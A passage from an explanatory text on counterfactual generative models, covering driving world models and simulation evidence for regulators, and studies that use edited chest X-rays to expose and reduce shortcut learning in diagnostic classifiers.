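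The British company Wayve has developed a series of models called GAIA. Its *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates matching views from several cameras. The model's inputs include the car's own motion, the positions of other road users, the environment and the type of road. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor. According to James (2025), a trade journalist, Wayve designed it specifically to evaluate driving systems. Specifying where other road users go makes a test repeatable, but it does not establish where they would have gone if the car had acted differently.

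NVIDIA's Cosmos models are openly available, so outsiders can test them. In What-If World, Cosmos-Predict2 usually failed to show the right difference in outcome.

### Changing the action in a recorded drive

After a near miss, an investigator may want to know what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two published models, Vista and DrivingWorld, can predict such outcomes. The study used CARLA, a driving simulator that can rerun the same scene with a different action. In one scenario, a red car came out of a side street just after the action changed.

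Developers usually give a model the frames up to that moment, called H, and the new action a′. This produces a sample from

P(Y | H, a′),

where Y is the video that follows. The investigator's question concerns

P(Y under a′ | H, F),

where F is the rest of the recording. Only F reveals that the red car was about to appear. Without it, even a perfect model can only guess, so leaving out the red car is not necessarily a sign that the model has learned the wrong effects of braking.

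Zhang and colleagues scored each video from 0 (it matched a run without the event) to 1 (it matched the true counterfactual). Over 186 cases, Vista averaged 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31. The researchers then used F to recover the missing information. They estimated the distance of each recorded pixel, moved the pixels to where they would appear from the camera's new position, and had each model fill in the gaps. Vista's average rose to 0.70 and DrivingWorld's to 0.67.

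Most of the improvement came from moving the pixels, which alone gave 0.68 and 0.67, while the models mainly improved the picture. The method also assumes that other road users do what they did in the recording, so it is a form of log replay with a movable camera. Zhang and colleagues limit it to about one second after the change, before other drivers have had much time to respond. An investigator studying the next five seconds still needs a model of how those drivers would react.

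### Turning safe scenes into dangerous ones

Instead of changing the self-driving car's action, developers can change somebody else's. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, look for the road user whose behaviour is keeping a scene safe, such as a driver who waits before joining a main road. Their system works with paths on a map, not video. For vehicles whose paths cross, the danger score is

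relative speed ÷ (difference in arrival time + 0.5).

A car with a relative speed of 10 metres per second that would reach the crossing point 1.5 seconds after the self-driving car scores 5. One at 12 metres per second that would arrive 5.5 seconds after it scores 2, so the system picks the first car. A diffusion model then generates new paths for all road users. While the model removes the noise, the system steers the chosen car towards the crossing point and shrinks the difference in arrival time. The other road users respond as the model learned from recordings.

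In simulations of 8 to 10 seconds, CounterScene produced collisions in 22.7% of cases, compared with 15.3% for STRIVE and 12.3% for CCDiff, two earlier methods. Its paths also stayed closer to the original recording, at an average distance of 1.88 metres, compared with 2.72 for STRIVE and 2.09 for CCDiff. On recordings from another dataset, CounterScene and CCDiff both reached a collision rate of 40.2% after seven seconds, but CounterScene again stayed closer to the original.

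With everything else the same, CounterScene's choice of car made little difference to the collision rate, which was 11.0% compared with 10.0% for a random choice. The main benefit was a smaller change to the scene, as the paths deviated by 0.72 metres with CounterScene's choice and 1.02 metres with a random one.

A small deviation doesn't prove that the other drivers' reactions are realistic. The model learned them from ordinary traffic, which contains few near misses, and tests by Schofield and colleagues show that learned traffic may fail to react at all. The collision rates don't estimate real risk either, because Jing and colleagues generated 16 versions of each scene and kept the most dangerous. Such scenes are most useful for finding faults. Developers need to check that a competent driver could have avoided a collision before they blame the policy for it.

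### Simulation as evidence for regulators

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence of safety, but they have to show that their simulation tools are credible. The regulation sets out five properties to assess:

- what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
- how accurately it reproduces the target data
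- how sound its data and algorithms are
- what training and experience its users need
- how suitable it is for assessing this driving system in the conditions where the system will operate

A video model may reproduce recorded drives almost perfectly and still give the wrong collision rate for a driving policy that turns without checking for traffic. To support a claim about such a policy, a manufacturer would have to check how the simulated traffic reacts to actions that the recorded drivers avoided.

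On a closed track, a test car could brake at randomly chosen moments while people who don't know the schedule drive behind it at a safe distance, and engineers could compare their reactions with those of the simulated drivers. Turning into the path of an oncoming car is too dangerous to test this way, so evidence about the most dangerous actions has to come from soft dummy vehicles, driving simulators with human participants, or records of real crashes.

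## Counterfactual scans and shortcuts in medical diagnosis

Nobody can scan the same patient at the same moment with and without a disease, so researchers use generators to edit real scans. So far they have mainly used the edited scans to test and train diagnostic classifiers, networks that estimate the probability of a disease from a scan. These classifiers often learn shortcuts, because a scan also contains traces of how the hospital made it and of any treatment the patient has already had.

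### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported that their classifiers could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers the way several of these groups had. They took 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The classifiers did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Training on Spanish X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 didn't solve the problem, perhaps because the COVID-19 cases came from more hospitals and a different period.

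To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. The networks made the lungs whiter or darker, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also changed the borders of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped these letters between X-rays by hand, which shifted the classifiers' predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

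Testing a classifier at another hospital doesn't always reveal a shortcut. COVID-19 patients were positioned differently from other patients in both the international and the Spanish collections, so a classifier could use positioning to identify them in either one. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the classifiers' performance.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The curated collections could still contain other shortcuts, such as positioning. A systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcuts as a major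 reason.

### Chest drains and newer models

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can use it as a shortcut. Such a classifier would do worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

The usual measure of a classifier is the AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* that an older network had an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without.

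Newer models that learn from X-rays together with radiologists' reports show a similar pattern. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. Five were better at detecting pneumothorax on X-rays with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure suited to rare diseases. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had no such gap, but that doesn't show it is robust, because it detected pneumothorax no better than chance in another collection of X-rays.

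Pedersen and colleagues examined one of the six, MedCLIP, by training simple classifiers on its internal activations to detect pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.840 for X-rays with drains and 0.812 for those without. This small gap is hard to interpret. The researchers split X-rays both with and without a pneumothorax by drain status, so if the labels were right, a drain could not have helped separate sick from healthy patients within either group. The gap might instead exist because the pneumothoraces that doctors drain are easier to see.

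Some labels were also wrong. Another network had labelled the drains in patients without a pneumothorax, and when Pedersen and colleagues checked five of the images, they found that three labelled "no drain" did contain one. The drain classifier in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUC of 0.84 on a test set of only 60 images, so the researchers kept only its most confident labels.

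Comparing groups of patients cannot prove that a classifier uses a shortcut, because the groups may differ in other ways. A more direct test is to change only the drain in the same patient's X-ray.

### The direction of cause

Knowing whether the disease causes the image or the image causes the label helps predict what can go wrong. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole could change a doctor's visual judgment that it looks suspicious, so predicting that judgment is a causal task, from cause to effect. The edit would not change the result of a biopsy. Predicting that result is an anticausal task, from effect to cause, because cancer affects how the mole looks.

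The direction determines which differences between hospitals can mislead a classifier:

| What differs | Direction of the task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' anatomy | Causal | Older patients |
| How people label the images | Causal | A different grading scale |
| How common the disease is | Anticausal | Screening instead of a specialist clinic |
| How the disease affects the body | Anticausal | Different visible signs of the same disease |
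| How the hospital makes the image | Either | A different scanner |

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. In a clinic where half of the patients have cancer, a patient who tests positive has a 90% chance of having it. In a screening programme where 1% have cancer, the chance is only about 8%, even though cancers look the same in both places. Developers can correct for this if they know how common the disease is, but if hospitals label images differently, someone may have to relabel some of them.

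The way researchers select patients can also create a shortcut. Doctors biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious, so a collection of biopsied moles doesn't represent moles in general.

Selection can even create a link between two unrelated traits. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and 10% have a pacemaker, independently. If a collection includes only patients with at least one of the two, it has 90 with pneumonia alone, 90 with a pacemaker alone and 10 with both. Everyone in it without a pacemaker has pneumonia, compared with 10% of those with one. A classifier could then do well on this collection by predicting pneumonia whenever it detects no pacemaker, but it would fail on ordinary patients.

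### Exposing shortcuts with edited scans

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to add chest drains to X-rays or remove them in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. A separate drain classifier guided the edit, and an automatic mask confined it to a small part of the image. The researchers trained three pneumothorax classifiers on datasets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain. They measured how much each classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed when only the drain was meant to change.

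| Pneumothorax patients with a drain in training | AUC, similar test data | AUC, balanced test data | Average change in score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The classifier that performed best on data like its training set relied most on drains. Adding a drain raised its score by 0.22 on average, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, so an audit that only removed drains would have missed most of the effect.

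A more recent study found a similar problem with an X-ray's view, the direction from which it is taken. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained ten classifiers to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They varied how strongly the disease was linked to the view in the training data, then used their generator, RadCF, to change the view in test images. This changed 11% of the effusion predictions when the training data had no artificial link and 47% when the link was strongest. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

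RadCF's edits are imperfect. After RadCF changed the view, a separate classifier found the original effusion status in only 72.6% of images. Some of the mismatches may be the classifier's errors, but in others the edit may have altered the disease. Such alterations could explain some of the 11%, but they don't easily explain the rise to 47%, because all ten classifiers were tested on the same kind of edit.

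Diagnostic models can use signs of one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a text-guided generator to add one disease or abnormality to normal X-rays, then ran four existing models on the edited images. In all four, adding one finding changed the predictions for others. ElixrB's predictions for pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its other predictions by 20 to 58 points.

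However, RoentMod also added findings that nobody had requested. A radiologist and a radiologist in training examined 800 edited X-rays. For most requested findings other than an enlarged heart, they saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images. For pulmonary oedema they saw one in 92%, which makes medical sense because heart disease often causes the oedema. A model that reports an enlarged heart in such an image may be right, so part of what looks like a shortcut in the four models could be a correlation that the generator has learned.

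### Training on edited scans

Edited scans can also supply combinations that are rare in real data, such as a pneumothorax without a drain. Xing and colleagues added X-rays edited to change the view to their training data. In the most biased setting, changing the view then altered 11.5% of predictions, compared with 59.3% without the extra images. Repeating rare combinations from the real data did not keep the rate of altered predictions close to its unbiased level, and neither did cropping, rotating or recolouring the images. But the researchers also used edited images to measure the improvement, so these figures alone do not show that the classifier diagnoses real patients better.

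Cooke and colleagues tested that on real X-rays. Training on edited scans raised the AUC by 3% to 19% on two collections, and by 1% to 11% for five of six findings in external tests. Models trained on much larger collections still did better on some outside data. The classifier also learned a new shortcut from the edited scans. Each had only one added finding, so the classifier reported one finding too rarely when another was present. A generator that can add several findings at once might avoid this.

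### Explaining a diagnosis

A counterfactual explanation is an edited image that is similar to the original but that the classifier classifies differently. The COVID-19 study used generative networks to make such images. The edits usually changed the classifiers' output, and some of them altered letters in the image, which showed that the classifiers relied partly on features irrelevant to the disease.

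Smaller edits make it easier to see which parts of an image affected a classifier's answer. Weng and colleagues compared their method, FastDiME, with an earlier one, DiME, by editing chest X-rays to change the answers of a pacemaker classifier. FastDiME changed the pixels less on average (0.090, compared with 0.111 for DiME) and shifted the classifier's confidence almost as much (0.755, compared with 0.798). On photographs of faces, FastDiME was about 16 times as fast as DiME.

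This kind of explanation describes the classifier, not the patient. If erasing a letter in the corner changes the diagnosis, the image correctly explains a bad classifier, but it doesn't show how the patient's chest would have looked without COVID-19. A doctor looking at a map of all the changes may also miss a shortcut among them. Weng and colleagues therefore prefer to change one suspected shortcut and measure the result.

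### One chest drain and three requests

Suppose a patient's lung collapses, a doctor inserts a drain, and an X-ray taken shortly afterwards shows both. Someone then asks a generator for a picture with a healthy lung. There are at least three things this could mean:

| Request | Lung | Drain |
|---|---|---|
| "Had the lung never collapsed" | Expanded | Absent |
| "Now that it has healed" | Expanded, perhaps with traces of the injury | Present until a doctor removes it |
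| "Change only the lung" | Expanded | Exactly where it was |

The first request is a counterfactual about the patient's history. The doctor inserted the drain because of the collapse, so without the collapse there would be no drain, unless the doctor had also needed to remove fluid. The second is for a prediction of a later scan, in which the patient's posture and breathing may differ too. The third is to change one feature of the image and hold the others fixed, including those that the collapse caused.

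A generator that has learned only what goes together does not distinguish between these requests. Suppose that its training collection contains 1,000 X-rays:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 150 | 50 |
| Expanded lung | 40 | 760 |

Only 5% of the X-rays with an expanded lung show a drain (40 of 800). A generator that follows this proportion will remove the drain from 95% of its pictures, whatever the user meant. It will usually give the right picture for the first request and the wrong one for the third. It will also usually give the wrong picture for the second request if the user wants to see the chest while the drain is still in.

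The opposite edit is more dangerous. Suppose a doctor wants to know what would happen if they removed the drain now, and asks for the same X-ray without it. Of the 810 X-rays without a drain, 760 (94%) show an expanded lung, so the generator will usually show one. The doctor may take this as a sign that removing the drain is safe, but most patients in the collection had no drain because their lungs were healthy. Removing this patient's drain could make the collapse worse.

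An audit can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a pneumothorax classifier gives these scores:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expanded lung | 0.8 | 0.1 |

An auditor asks for a healthy version of the first X-ray, and the generator removes both the collapsed lung and the chest drain. The score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the auditor concludes that the classifier recognises collapsed lungs. Changing only the lung would have lowered the score to 0.8, while removing only the drain would have lowered it to 0.2. The auditor needs these separate edits to discover that the classifier mostly detects drains.

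The enlarged hearts in RoentMod's images show that an edit can add features that usually accompany the requested one. Weng and colleagues warn that a generator may also change the disease when it edits the drain. To make this less likely, they guided their edits with a classifier trained only on patients with the disease, so it could not use the disease to recognise a drain.

An explicit causal graph lets the user specify which other attributes an edit may change, but the graph has to be correct. Ibrahim, Warr and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Deep Causal Generative Models*, edited pleural effusions using a graph whose only link between the labelled attributes runs from age to disease. Xing and colleagues also tried a graph with an arrow from effusion to view, because patients with a severe effusion are less mobile and more often have their X-ray lying down. Removing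 the effusion changes no other attribute under the first graph, but may also change the view under the second. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the true causal processes behind medical images are unknown, and that a wrong graph removes any guarantee that the edited image is correct.

Xing and colleagues compared edits that kept the view fixed with edits that let the effusion status affect the view. In cases where the causal graph implied a new view, both kinds of edit showed the requested effusion status 82.7% of the time. Letting the view change produced less realistic images that were harder to turn back into the original.

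Changing the disease was also the hardest of the four basic edits tested. RadCF's images showed the requested effusion status 65.9% of the time and the requested view 99.6% of the time. A hierarchical VAE succeeded in 99.1% of its effusion edits but preserved the patient's apparent sex in only 77.1% of them.

### Forecasting disease and treatment

Rasal and colleagues give a more ambitious example of a counterfactual question: how a patient's tumour would have progressed under a different treatment. Most edits so far are simpler. RadCF, for example, can show how a patient's X-ray might look if the patient were older, but it does not predict which diseases the patient will develop or how treatment will affect them.

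Cooke and colleagues compared their edited X-rays with real follow-up scans of patients who had developed the same finding within two years. The edited scans were closer to the originals than the follow-ups were on one measure of similarity, but further away on another. This comparison tests whether an edit preserves the patient's anatomy. Researchers testing a forecast would need to compare the generated scan with the same patient's follow-up, as Pawlowski and colleagues suggested for brain scans.

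Even a generator that passed this test could be wrong about treatment. Hospital records have the same problem as the braking log, because doctors choose treatments for a reason. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, describe a well-known example. Hospitals treated pneumonia patients more aggressively if they also had asthma, and fewer of these patients died, so in the records asthma seems to protect people with pneumonia. A program that treated this correlation as causal might recommend less treatment for pneumonia patients with asthma.

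A scan may show some of the reasons for a doctor's choice of treatment, such as the size of a tumour, but not the patient's general fitness or wishes. Doctors can help judge whether the records include everything that affects both treatment and outcome, but no one can prove this from the records alone.

A randomised trial removes the problem, because chance decides who gets which treatment. A generator trained on scans from a trial could therefore learn how each treatment changes scans in patients like those who took part. But trials are usually smaller than hospital archives and often exclude older or sicker patients.

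A trial still can't show what would have happened to one particular patient, just as it couldn't distinguish the two coin machines. Suppose tumours shrink in 50% of patients who take a drug and 30% of those who don't. One patient takes the drug and the tumour shrinks. The chance that it would have shrunk without the drug is 60% if the drug never stops a tumour from shrinking, but could be as low as zero if the drug sometimes does.

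One generator could therefore show a smaller tumour without the drug in 60% of such patients, another could show it in none, and both could match the trial's results. Nobody can check which is right, because a treated patient can't also be scanned as they would have been without the drug. A scan taken after the patient stops the drug comes later and may still show the drug's effects. Researchers can compare a large set of generated scans with the trial's untreated group, but this only tests whether the generator is right on average. Testing for composition, effectiveness and reversibility doesn't establish whether it is right about an individual patient either.

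### Counterfactual diagnosis without images

Richens, Lee and Johri applied counterfactual reasoning to diagnosis. Conventional programs rank diseases by their probability given the symptoms, but a disease can be probable without having caused the symptoms. In one of their examples, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among smokers but unlikely to have caused these symptoms, and angina is a better explanation.

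The researchers therefore also ranked diseases by how many of the patient's symptoms they would expect to disappear if a doctor cured that disease alone. Suppose the smoker has a 40% chance of emphysema and a 30% chance of angina. If emphysema causes none of the symptoms, curing it would remove none. If angina, when present, is the only cause of two of them, curing it would remove 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 symptoms on average. The counterfactual ranking therefore puts angina above emphysema, reversing the conventional order. A second counterfactual measure, which counts the symptoms that would remain if the disease were their only possible cause, gave almost the same results.

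The calculation requires assumptions about how diseases cause symptoms. In the model that Richens and colleagues used, each disease triggers each of its symptoms with a certain probability, independently of the other diseases, and no disease prevents a symptom. Doctors and epidemiologists supplied the probabilities. The conventional and counterfactual programs used the same model and differed only in how they ranked the diseases.

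The researchers tested the programs and 44 doctors on 1,671 written cases. Each doctor diagnosed at least 50 of them and could list several diseases for each. The programs had to give lists of the same length, and an answer counted as correct if it included the true disease.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.4% |
| Conventional ranking | 72.5% |
| Counterfactual ranking | 77.3% |

The counterfactual ranking placed the true disease higher than the conventional ranking did in 24.7% of cases and lower in 1.9%. It helped most with very rare diseases, which it ranked higher in 32.9% of cases. Its first choice was only 2.5% more accurate. The larger benefit was further down the list, where a doctor looks for other diseases to rule out.

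The test used no images. Other doctors had written the cases, so the results don't show how well the method would work on real patients, whose records contain errors and gaps. To apply the method to scans, researchers would also need a program that recognises signs of disease without relying on shortcuts, and a causal model of how diseases produce those signs.

### Evidence for clinical use

The United States and the European Union regulate software that analyses scans for diagnosis as a medical device, so its maker has to provide evidence for the intended use. Castro and colleagues reported in 2020 that the US Food and Drug Administration, British health bodies and the World Health Organization were setting out good practice for developing and monitoring medical AI. Experts were also adapting clinical trial guidelines to cover it. Doctors worried most about whether a model would still work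 outside the setting where it was developed.

The evidence that a counterfactual generator needs depends on how people use its scans. If developers use them only to train a classifier, they can test it on real patients from other hospitals, including patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain. If doctors use the scans as explanations, researchers should check whether the scans improve their decisions. If the scans are meant to guide treatment, the developers need evidence about its effects, preferably from a randomised trial.

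All of these uses require more than realistic images. Readers in the RoentMod study judged 93% of the edited X-rays realistic, but the study included no real X-rays for comparison and did not test whether the images helped anyone diagnose a patient. RoentMod, RadCF and FastDiME are research tools that their developers tested on archived scans, and none of the studies reports routine use in patient care.
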